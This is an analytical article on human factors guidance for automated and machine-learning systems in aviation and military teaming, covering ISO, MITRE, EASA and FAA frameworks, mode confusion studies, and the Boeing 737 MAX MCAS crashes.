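ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), part 810, usually cited as ISO/TR 9241-810, is a technical report rather than a standard. It covers robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, from vehicles to smart buildings and software that tailors adverts. CEN (2022), the European standards committee, adopted the text unchanged. The report's stated focus is "issues not answers", with solutions left to future standards, and it does not define its main terms because other standards define them in conflicting ways. A company therefore cannot comply with it as it can with the HFDS.

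A designer can use it as a list of things to consider. The report groups the issues into six categories:

- effects of the system on a person
- interaction between the person and the system
- effects on people when several systems interact
- effects on organisations
- social, cultural and ethical issues
- effects that emerge across society

The third category matters most for people who supervise several machines. For example, two robots that each give way correctly could meet in a doorway and both wait, and testing either robot alone would not reveal the problem.

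The report's broadest claim is that the older ISO guidance, which treated a machine as a tool, is no longer enough because people and software agents can work as a team towards a shared goal. In support, the committee asks how two people working on a common task diagnose a problem between them, what safe state they can fall back on, and what changes if one of them is a machine. These are good questions, but the analysis behind them extrapolates from current products and draws partly on futurology, so it is better evidence of what experts worried about than of what operators do.

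### Turning research into requirements

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, offered more direct advice in 2017 in a paper on lessons from automation research. Her twenty guidelines for human-autonomy systems fall into three groups:

- To support the operator's understanding of the system, designers should automate only where necessary, prefer to automate routine tasks, keep the operator in control and in the loop, and avoid a proliferation of modes.
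- To limit complexity, they should keep the logic consistent and its branches few, and match the system's functions to users' goals.
- To support situation awareness, they should combine information so that its meaning is clear, help the operator project ahead, and let him judge how reliable the data and the system are.

Wiener and Curry would have recognized much of this guidance. But the advice to "automate only where necessary" is less helpful for a group of robots, because the fan-out calculation shows that a good deal of automation is necessary before design work starts.

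Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, thought that such findings were not reaching the people who buy and build military systems. Engineers talked about transparency, for example, without knowing what it meant as a requirement. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, screened 76 papers, summarised 39 and sorted the advice into ten themes. Two themes concern the design process and the presentation of information. The other eight concern what the system does:

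| Theme | What the design must support |
|---|---|
| Observability | Seeing what the automation is doing and how far it has got |
| Predictability | Anticipating what it will do next |
| Directability | Redirecting it, stopping it or taking over |
| Directing attention | Person and machine pointing each other to important information |
| Exploring the solution space | Generating and comparing several courses of action |
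| Adaptability | Recognising an unexpected situation and recovering from it |
| Common ground | Keeping shared assumptions and intentions up to date |
| Calibrated trust | Knowing when to rely on the automation and when to watch it more closely |

They then wrote requirements for each theme. One for observability is that the system "shall provide information about how automation activities may evolve in the future". Their example is a fighter jet's automatic ground-avoidance system, which displays two chevrons that move toward each other as automatic recovery approaches. Another requirement is that a person must be able to enter information that the algorithm had not considered. A project developing a planning tool might rewrite this requirement to let a commander enter the troops' speed, given casualties and the weight of their supplies, so that the tool can use it to calculate fuel.

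*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) combines the themes with a method for interviewing users and a set of adaptable requirements. The 2017 paper suggested focusing each interview on three to five themes, because eight were probably too many.

As in the HFDS, "shall" is binding only under a contract and doesn't indicate stronger evidence. The requirement that a system convey where its performance is unacceptable cites a 2014 conference paper that was itself an attempt to identify requirements. Developers can meet this requirement only if they know where the system performs unacceptably, and they often learn that only from its failures. The main benefit is that each requirement comes with its rationale and a reference to its source, so a team that rewrites one can still see its purpose.

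### An operator in control, or a member of a team?

Endsley wants the operator in control, while the MITRE researchers write about partners and teammates. The argument for control begins with Billings's axiom about responsibility and authority. A practical argument, which McDermott and colleagues accept in their 2017 paper, is that the people on the scene will always know something the automation does not, so they must be able to stop it, override it or control it by hand.

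There are two main arguments for treating the machine as a team member. The first is that someone with eight robots cannot direct each of them and has to delegate to a system that watches the group and reports problems, much as a junior crew member would. The second is that operators make bad decisions, as they did when they second-guessed the automation in the pedestrian experiment. R&D World describes an Army research framework intended to keep the person as the central authority while enabling robots to "detect and mitigate" human decisions that would lead to catastrophe.

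The two sides disagree less about authority than their vocabulary suggests, since McDermott and colleagues, Barnes and colleagues and the Army framework all leave the person in charge. The remaining dispute is whether the machine may act against the operator's wishes. "Mitigate" could mean warning a soldier or blocking his command. The HFDS advises against such vetoes except when time is too short. Comparing the person and machine to a human team doesn't settle the dispute, because human teams have different rules about who may overrule whom, and a co-pilot may take over from an incapacitated captain while a private can't countermand a lieutenant.

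Calling a machine a team member may also lead people to expect too much of it, because a human colleague usually notices when a plan has stopped making sense and can be held to account afterwards. Research on teams is valuable because it identifies behaviour that a designer can specify, such as reporting an obstacle before the operator asks. It makes sense for the requirements to describe that behaviour and state who has final authority in each situation, without using the word "teammate".

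### Fighter crews and swarms

Fighter pilots may soon have to direct several drones while sitting in a moving cockpit. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a German Aerospace Center (DLR) display for this purpose. A planning system proposes what each drone should do, and the pilot supervises the plan, adapts it or chooses another.

The DLR team borrowed much of its design. It used a method that Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1986 to break a mission down into levels of detail, from overall success to the state of an engine. The display always shows the top three levels and shows the rest on request. Icons stay grey when everything is normal and turn yellow or red when something deviates, similar to the amber and red alerts in airliners.

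Existing rules were less helpful for comparing plans. In one example, the drones are about to attack an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The planner offers two alternatives, and the display shows them side by side on a map and a timeline, in blue and brown. One plan might have a better chance of completing the tasks while the other loses fewer drones. The HFDS's advice to rank proposals is hard to follow here because the ranking depends on how much the drones are worth, and the pilot or his commander has to judge that.

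Each plan also has percentages for compliance with the mission's objectives, risk and expected success. In one illustration, 60 per cent compliance and 80 per cent risk produce an expected success rate of 40 per cent. Ernst and colleagues describe the success rate as the sum of the other two measures, but 40 is not a simple sum of 60 and 80. A pilot would need to know what the percentage meant before sacrificing a drone to raise it by five points.

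In earlier simulations, airline and drone pilots using this general style of display identified abnormal system states accurately. Several fighter pilots helped design the new version, but the team had not yet evaluated it with them. There is therefore some evidence for the borrowed parts but none yet for the comparison of plans.

In *Human Factors and HMI for Future Air Domain*, Alfredson, Villani and colleagues describe six interface concepts from a Swedish-Brazilian project that includes the aircraft maker Saab. One would explain the drones' intentions to the pilot and the pilot's intentions to the drones, which covers both halves of Billings's last principle. Another would let a pilot, a ground station and software on the drone pass control among themselves. The guidance for remotely piloted aircraft already covers showing who has control and whether settings match, but it assumes that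 a person hands over control and another person takes it. Designers therefore have to write their own rule for when software offers control of a drone to a pilot who is too busy to take it. The project still has to test these concepts in simulators.

Existing guidance applies less well to swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 papers and found very little design guidance. Many swarm interfaces derive from research on piloted aircraft or single drones and scale badly. In one study, an improved display let an operator manage four drones, but he still had to command them one at a time. In another, 100 people compared two ways of showing 50 drones, and a heat map did better on usability and acceptance than a dot for each drone. This is reasonable evidence for using heat maps as an overview, but it does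 not show that operators could find a single faulty drone on them.

Fan-out does not help here either, because an operator who commands the whole swarm at once does not attend to each drone in turn. Steane and colleagues suggest building on meaningful human control, a concept from legal and ethical debates about autonomous systems. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, to have enough information about the consequences, and to be properly trained. An operator can hardly make conscious decisions about the movements of each of 50 drones, so a designer first has to establish which decisions the requirement should cover.

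Alfredson and colleagues propose four levels of interaction, at which the operator controls the whole swarm, a group within it, a single drone, or a drone's sensors and equipment. The operator would switch levels as the mission required. These levels are modes, so the cockpit guidance on making the active mode obvious applies here too. An operator who thought he had selected one drone could turn the whole swarm. Cockpit guidance doesn't cover what a drone should do if the operator sends it to inspect a building and then orders the whole swarm home.

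## What do aviation authorities ask of machine learning that works with a pilot or controller?

Most automation covered by the older rules follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, a developer adjusts a general-purpose model until its outputs fit a set of example data. Companies have proposed such models for spotting other aircraft with a camera, suggesting radio frequencies to pilots and resolving conflicts for controllers. EASA has written detailed objectives for how these systems should work with people. In September 2026 these objectives were still guidance and proposals, although EASA had already made an early version binding on individual projects.

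### Why a learned function is hard to specify

Under 25.1302, cockpit equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously. The designer of conventional equipment can usually state the logic behind its behaviour. For example, a conflict aid might alert the controller whenever it predicts that two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other. The code, the manual, the training course and the tests are all based on that rule. The developer of a learned aid instead has examples of past traffic and a score for how well the model handles them. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up applying, and perhaps it can't be written down. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that such behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Flow-down means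 dividing a requirement for the whole system into requirements for its parts.

A learned model can still be predictable in the sense that, once its parameters stop changing, it normally gives the same output for the same input. Its developer may still be unable to work out what it will do with a new input. The cockpit rule concerns a different kind of predictability, whether the crew can anticipate what the equipment will do. Pilots don't read an ordinary autopilot's code either, so a learned function could in principle comply, but its manufacturer would have no written logic to teach them.

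In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning, which proposes "learning assurance" to fill part of this gap. The developer defines the conditions in which the model is meant to work, such as certain altitudes and weather, and collects data that represent them. The developer must then show that the model performs well on data not used in training. In safety assessments, engineers normally treat only hardware as subject to random failure and don't calculate a failure rate for software. Because a learned model is statistical, the developer must also identify its sources of uncertainty and reduce their effects.

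Existing rules protect controllers less than pilots. EASA considers the European version of 25.1302 a valid starting point for systems that assist pilots. The European regulation on air traffic management covers controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters, but EASA found no requirement in it to consider human factors when designing equipment. The regulation requires safety assessments to include the people affected by a change, though not necessarily from a human factors perspective.

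### Who has authority at each level

EASA classifies a system by what it does for the end user (the pilot, controller or other person who works with it) and by how much authority that person keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The classification builds on the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000.

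| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Display that detects nearby traffic |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Assistant that suggests where to divert |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts under the user's direction, with tasks divided in advance | Full | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing |
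| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts, and can change the division of tasks | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Acts on its own unless the user overrides it for safety | Limited, after an alert | Fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Acts without a user | None | Fully autonomous flight |

The level is set when the system is designed and reflects the most the system can do. A virtual co-pilot is therefore at level 2B even while the pilot is only asking it about the weather. A manufacturer that is unsure which level applies should assume the higher one, which generally has more objectives to meet. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA also lists a level 0 for systems that process information but don't interact directly with the user and aren't linked to decisions.

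The scheme is too coarse to replace the older ten-level scale. Level 2A includes both systems that carry out an action the pilot has chosen and systems that choose an action themselves, subject to the pilot's veto. In the experiment with robots and pedestrians, operators made safer decisions when they had a veto than when the robot had to wait for their consent. Designers have to choose between these arrangements, and they can't use the level to do so.

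At level 2B, the pilot has only partial authority, yet EASA holds her accountable for the operation and expects her to be able to intervene in every action. If she checks everything the virtual co-pilot does, it will save her little work, but otherwise she is accountable for unchecked decisions made by somebody else's software. EASA considers accountability at levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice and expects to reconsider it for level 3. There is some justification for leaving it unchanged, since a captain already answers for a co-pilot's work, although a human co-pilot can lose his licence and can explain his actions to investigators.

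EASA's limits on what it will approve make this less urgent. Aviation engineers grade software from A to E, and a failure at grade A could be catastrophic. For supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, EASA will initially accept no learned components at grades A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only grade D. The model must also be frozen at approval, so it can't keep learning in service. Under these limits, a virtual co-pilot could help with many tasks but could not take over those in which a software error could destroy the aircraft.

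### What an explanation has to achieve

EASA separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and controllers need. An investigator may want to know how individual inputs affected the model, while a controller with an aircraft waiting for an answer needs something much shorter. EASA thinks level 1A systems need no new rules on explanation because they do not change how the person works. Specific objectives for explanation start at level 1B, which would include the hypothetical conflict aid that proposes a turn or a climb.

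In Objective EXP-12, EASA asks for explanations that a person "can use … to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action". It suggests including the system's goal, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. The conflict aid might state that it proposes the turn because that adds less flying time, and that it used the noon wind forecast. Giving the forecast's time could help with a problem that the HFDS does not resolve, because a controller could then notice that the proposal depends on old information.

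A manufacturer could collect evidence for this objective by giving controllers 20 sound proposals and 20 flawed ones, mixed together. The results below are invented.

| Display | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Correct decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Explanation A | 19 | 15 | 24 |
| Explanation B | 17 | 4 | 33 |

Explanation A makes controllers accept more proposals, both correct and wrong, so it doesn't help them tell the two apart. Explanation B meets the objective much better, although controllers might like it less. A trial in which half the proposals are wrong would make controllers more suspicious than they are at work, so the manufacturer would need further trials in which errors are rare.

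EASA does not set a pass mark for such a trial. It also does not specify how much detail is enough, because too little may confuse the user and too much takes time to read. It wants the designer to consider the task, the user's experience, the time available and how much the user trusts the system. It notes that people who trust a system might accept less detail, but designing on that basis is risky because a controller who trusts the aid too much would then have less information to catch its mistakes.

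The timing of an explanation is easier to test. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation may not help until afterwards. A manufacturer can list these cases, decide when each explanation should appear, and measure whether it appears then.

The objective on validity, EXP-17, is the hardest to assess. The manufacturer "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation", but EASA proposes no way to show this. An explanation could be clear, timely and plausible without describing what produced the output. For example, the aid might give wind as the reason for a proposed turn when the model had mostly responded to the type of aircraft. User trials alone would not expose this, because controllers can judge only whether an explanation makes sense. The developer would have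 to change the wind in the input and check whether the proposed turn changes as the explanation implies.

EASA also expects the system to monitor whether it is operating in the conditions it was designed for, and how confident it is in its output. Users need training in how to respond to the warnings this monitoring produces. Such monitoring goes further than the HFDS, which recommends only an alert when an aid can't process a situation. It would detect that a conflict aid trained on airliners was handling a formation of fighters, but it might miss the old wind forecast, because yesterday's wind can be well within the normal range.

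### A system that disagrees with its user

Most of EASA's teaming objectives apply to level 2B, where the person and the system are supposed to share information and renegotiate who does what. EASA wants the system to propose better plans in complex situations, give its reasons, and act on the user's rejection of a proposal. When something fails, the system should identify the cause, recommend a remedy and warn of the consequences.

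Two of these objectives are difficult to reconcile. Under the one on shared situation awareness, the manufacturer should ensure that the shared picture "reflects that of the end user", and the system should be able to change its own picture when the user asks. But objective HF-07 requires the system to "detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation". On both likely accounts of the Strasbourg crash, the crew believed the aircraft was descending gently, so a system that adopted their picture would have had no reason to warn them. A useful design would record what the pilots seem to believe separately from what the instruments show, and alert them when the two differ. EASA's definition of the system's picture allows this, since it includes the state of the user as well as the aircraft, but the objectives do not require the separation.

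HF-07 also needs a definition of a poor decision, and EASA accepts that this depends on the situation and on what the person knew at the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts could agree on a definition and that 20 out of 1,000 urgent decisions were poor. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the poor decisions and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the good ones would produce 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its alerts would interrupt a pilot who was doing the right thing. The problem is general, because good decisions by trained crews greatly outnumber poor ones. EASA suggests stress in the user's voice as one sign of trouble, but using it would probably add false alerts, since people also make good decisions under stress.

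If the system uses ordinary speech, it must also recognise when the user has misunderstood it. It might compare the user's reply and control inputs with the expected ones, then ask what the user intended. EASA describes a more restricted alternative, with a fixed vocabulary and grammar like those of air traffic radio, which makes errors easier to spot but is less flexible. I think the restricted version is the better starting point for a cockpit, because pilots already know how to read back a fixed phrase. EASA also warns that human-like conversation can make users too confident in what the system can do, and asks designers to make its limits known.

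### What EASA has made binding

EASA's concept papers are not binding in themselves, but their objectives can become requirements for a particular project. After some companies proposed to put neural networks, a type of machine learning model, into aircraft, EASA decided that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. It therefore issued a special condition for aircraft that use machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). Under this condition, an applicant must show compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper, from December 2021, including any that begin with "the applicant should".

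EASA took longer to propose general rules. It published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. The proposal covers assistance (level 1) and teaming (level 2). The specifications are meant to apply across aviation, so EASA still has to connect them to the rules for each area, such as aircraft design, air traffic management and the licensing of controllers.

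In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper. It adds advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent, and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Comments were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). In September, EASA still described both this paper and the 2025 amendment as proposals, so a manufacturer applying then had to meet the existing rules and any special condition, and could use the 2024 concept paper as an indication of what EASA would expect.

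*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides Waller presented in November 2025, shows that the proposals also move over-reliance from the ethics assessment to the human factors objectives. This change is sensible because a design team can measure how often users accept wrong advice and alter the display in response.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work rather than a list of design objectives like EASA's. One principle is to distinguish learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The distinction matters because test results for a fixed model remain relevant until somebody changes the model or its surroundings, while a model that keeps learning may stop behaving like the version that was tested. EASA makes the same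 distinction by requiring a frozen model.

The FAA also warns against personifying AI. It wants engineers and regulators to treat these systems as computer systems, with responsibility remaining with the people who design and use them. EASA is less consistent. One of its papers uses the term "situation representation" for the machine's data to avoid implying awareness, but also predicts that AI systems "will soon become teammates". The FAA's language is better for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't remove the practical problems of designing and testing a system that can challenge a pilot's decisions.

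Another FAA principle is to work within the existing aviation system as far as possible. Cockpit equipment must therefore still meet the requirements of 25.1302, whether a programmer wrote the function or a model learned it. This prevents a manufacturer from escaping an established safety requirement by calling its product AI. However, the existing guidance assumes the manufacturer can explain the function's logic, so the FAA and the manufacturer may have to work out case by case what would replace that explanation.

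Both authorities look to industry for some of the missing methods. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard for machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In March 2024, EASA listed the joint group's work as unfinished and planned to use it to complete its advice on compliance. In November 2025, Waller still showed the group among those contributing to EASA's guidance. The joint standard covers process, like DO-178C, the successor to DO-178A for conventional software. A company that follows it could show that it selected its data and trained its model carefully, but a controller might still misread the model's output.

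### Which objectives an authority could test now

A manufacturer can already use ordinary human factors methods to collect evidence for some of EASA's objectives, but it would first have to invent measures for others.

| What the system should do | Evidence available now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Present explanations clearly | Users describe in their own words what each one means | A pass mark |
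| Give explanations at the right time | Timed simulator trials | Little, once the designer has set the times |
| Warn of conditions outside its design | Inputs from beyond the stated limits | A way to find errors within the limits |
| Let users detect their own input errors | Deliberately wrong entries, with a readback before the system acts | A realistic rate for rare errors |
| Hold a picture that matches the user's | Questions during a simulation, compared with the system's data | A rule for cases in which the user is wrong |
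| Detect poor decisions | Recorded scenarios judged by experts | An agreed definition and a limit on false alerts |

The top four rows resemble work that cockpit manufacturers already do, and an authority could reasonably require it today. The last two rows state a goal but not how to measure it. Some of these measurements would be missing for conventional equipment too, since nobody can predict the probability of crew errors, according to EASA's guidance on 25.1302. With machine learning, the designer also may not know which situations will produce a wrong output, and so can't be sure of including them in the trial.

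In its 2024 paper, EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to do what some objectives describe, and that methods of compliance for the most critical systems are not yet available. It also writes that moving from human teams to teams of people and AI involves a complexity that "we are not able to fully comprehend as of today". EASA and its partners have partially applied the guidance to some of the paper's use cases, including a visual landing system with the company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. But Proxima, its example of a pilot and an AI system working as a team, is a virtual use case, so it provides no results from pilots.

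## Why have known faults continued after the rules were written?

Pilots still have trouble with ordinary autopilots and flight management computers, even as aviation authorities write objectives for machine learning. Two official reviews published seventeen years apart found much the same problems, although the FAA and the industry had acted on many of the first review's recommendations before the second came out.

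### The reviews of 1996 and 2013

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. According to Gawron, who wrongly calls the aircraft an A320, the pilots had accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the automation trims the aircraft to climb. Thinking they had switched the mode off, they pushed the nose down to continue the approach. The automation kept trimming the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

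The crash led the FAA to form a team with members from NASA and the European authorities, advised by three American universities. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (FAA, 1996), covers airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team read accident reports, incident reports and research, and met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. It heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft it examined, and pilots said they often asked, "What is it doing now?" The team attributed these problems to weaknesses across aviation, including design processes that neglected human performance and a lack of methods for evaluating it. According to Hansard (1997), Britain's Civil Aviation Authority was still considering the report's 51 recommendations in January 1997. One recommendation, that certification should examine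 whether a design leads crews into error, eventually led to 25.1302.

Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that a study had begun to update the 1996 findings. The resulting *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) drew on much more data. The working group coded 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports filed by pilots and controllers. It also had summaries from trained observers who had watched 9,155 ordinary flights, and it interviewed eleven airlines or other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

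| Fault | 1996 review | 2013 review |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | A concern for every aircraft type examined | Mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents |
| Over-reliance | Complacency, and disagreement over when to switch automation off | Overconfident pilots in about a quarter of the accidents |
| Flight management computer errors | Calls for better training, design guidelines and standard ways of entering data | The main input problem in the incident reports |

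The percentages describe only the accidents the working group selected as relevant, so they cannot show how common a fault is in airline flying. The 27 per cent figure represents about seven of 26 accidents. The observers' accounts are better evidence that the problem is routine, because most of those flights ended without incident. In a sample of flights whose crews used automation notably well or notably badly, the choice of modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor ratings in both climb and descent.

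In those accounts, some airlines had tried the usual remedy of telling pilots to call out every mode change, but crews who did this correctly still became confused. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what a mode would do. Several airlines thought they had stressed callouts so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

Some of the programming errors look more like faults in the computer than in the pilot. One airline described a flight management system that could not handle a simple instruction to reach a given level by a given point during the cruise. The pilot could enter the instruction the same way as a climb or descent restriction, and it would look right on the screen, but the resulting guidance would be wrong.

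### Measuring the complexity of mode logic

By the early 2000s, a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Boeing had found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode took its target altitude from the programmed flight plan.

The number of modes matters less than the rules for moving between them. For example, an aircraft in vertical speed mode can enter altitude hold mode in two ways. It levels off at its current altitude if the pilot presses the altitude hold button, and otherwise at the altitude selected on the panel.

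*Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft* (Vakil and Hansman, 2000) measures this branching with cyclomatic complexity, a software engineering measure that counts the independent paths through a program. A transition that depends on one condition scores 2, because it has one path for when the condition is met and another for when it isn't. Requiring a second condition raises the score to 3, and more conditions or possible outcomes raise it further.

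Vakil and Hansman then asked pilots in an online survey which transitions they found most complicated, and 93 replied. The manuals for the Boeing 737, Boeing 757 and Airbus A320 had enough detail to score 29 of the transitions the pilots named. These averaged 6.45, compared with 3.91 for 33 typical transitions on the two Boeings. The difference was statistically significant in comparisons of transitions on the same aircraft.

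This is reasonable evidence that branching logic makes transitions harder to follow. But the pilots volunteered, and the study recorded what they found complicated, not the mistakes they made. Also, among the transitions the pilots had named, those they rated much more complicated than a standard example did not score higher than those they rated only slightly more complicated. Vakil and Hansman suggested that pilots have simplified mental models of the system, which may differ from the manual.

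A designer could still use the score to choose which transitions to simplify or test with pilots. The 2013 working group recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and fewer, simpler modes only in the longer term.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mode training can help only with functions that pilots know about. In the first 737 MAX crash, a function that Boeing had not told the pilots about kept pushing the plane's nose down.

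The function was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to raise the nose when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the airflow. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it relied on one sensor at a time although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

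On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The captain countered it more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

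The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. That crew, with an additional pilot in the cockpit, eventually switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. They coped with the failure, as Boeing had assumed any crew would.

The NTSB examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem at once, pulling back on the column, trimming against the movement and, if necessary, following the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the failed sensor, so its test pilots did not face the shaking column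 and the other alerts at the same time. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews, two from Lion Air and one in the second MAX crash, responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had some warning of this. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic.

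Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, arguing that the runaway stabiliser procedure already covered a failure. An alert to warn the crew that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) listed all of this in its final report among nine contributing factors, together with faulty maintenance and poor coordination in the cockpit. It also found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots, though wrong, were consistent with the industry's guidelines.

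After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how a sensor failure would appear and instructed pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS in their 2022 final report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. It believed the crew could have recovered by following the procedures. That may be true, but the safety rating depended on crews responding correctly nearly every time, and two of the three crews that faced the failure crashed.

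### What changed after the crashes

In 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert a failure might set off, and to apply the same test to other airliners. It also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit tools that help a crew see which of several alerts points to the actual fault.

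The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and leaves the pilot able to overcome it with the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for a failure.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law the following month, deals with several of the failures directly:

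- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. For new designs, the manuals must describe the system and what to do if it fails.
- When a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing design, its safety assessment must consider the effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times.
- The FAA must check the human factors assumptions behind a critical design feature before it lets a manufacturer's own staff approve that feature.

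Congress softened another provision, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems met the current version of 25.1322. Two new MAX variants were not ready in time, and Congress exempted them in exchange for safety improvements across the MAX fleet, including a way to silence a false stall warning.

In 2024 the FAA revised its rule on system safety assessments and required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. Manufacturers have until May 2027 to put these systems in place, so as of October 2026 it is too early to judge that requirement.

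The duty to check assumptions about pilots is probably the most valuable change. In 2013 the FAA knew of no validated way to predict crew errors, but simulator trials can at least measure how long pilots take to respond to a given failure. If the trials included all the alerts and used ordinary airline pilots who didn't know what was coming, they would expose an assumption as wrong as the one about MCAS.

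### Did designers ignore the guidance?

Some designers probably missed the existing guidance or could not find it. Small manufacturers told the working group that they lacked reference material on designing for crews, and people it interviewed often asked, "where do we go for the best guidance?" Some manufacturers called in human factors specialists only for special projects, or relied on test pilots instead. Hobbs and Shively thought that an existing regulation or cockpit principle might have prevented some of the faults in control stations for unmanned aircraft, but they attributed other faults to a lack of suitable guidance. The crash near Nogales involved a fault of the first kind.

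Designers don't always follow rules even when they have them in front of them. In *Assessing the Usability of a User Interface Standard* (1991), Henrik Thovtrup and Jakob Nielsen gave a two-page standard to 26 students, whose designs complied with only 71 per cent of it. Professional developers at one company found just 4 of 12 deliberate deviations from their own standard in a sample system, and three of the company's products broke between 32 and 55 per cent of its mandatory rules. The designers relied heavily on the standard's examples and on other systems they knew. These were office programs, and aircraft manufacturers presumably do better because they have to prove compliance to an authority. But the HFDS automation chapter alone has 178 rules, and designers are unlikely to apply them all correctly.

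Neglect explains less of the problem at the large manufacturers. The working group found that these companies had involved human factors specialists in every stage of design, yet mode confusion continued in their aircraft. But a manufacturer can employ specialists without listening to them. An expert panel set up by the 2020 law reported in 2024 that Boeing gave human factors too little weight for its importance to safety, and gave pilots too little say in design.

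### Were the rules too vague, or too late?

The 1996 FAA team observed that people readily agree automation should be human-centred, but have much more trouble agreeing on how to achieve it. Certification pilots often had to judge a display for themselves, and manufacturers told the 2013 working group that results varied with who made the decision. This is good evidence that the rules were hard to apply consistently, but weaker evidence that vagueness caused the accidents, since nobody has compared designs approved under vague rules with those approved under specific ones.

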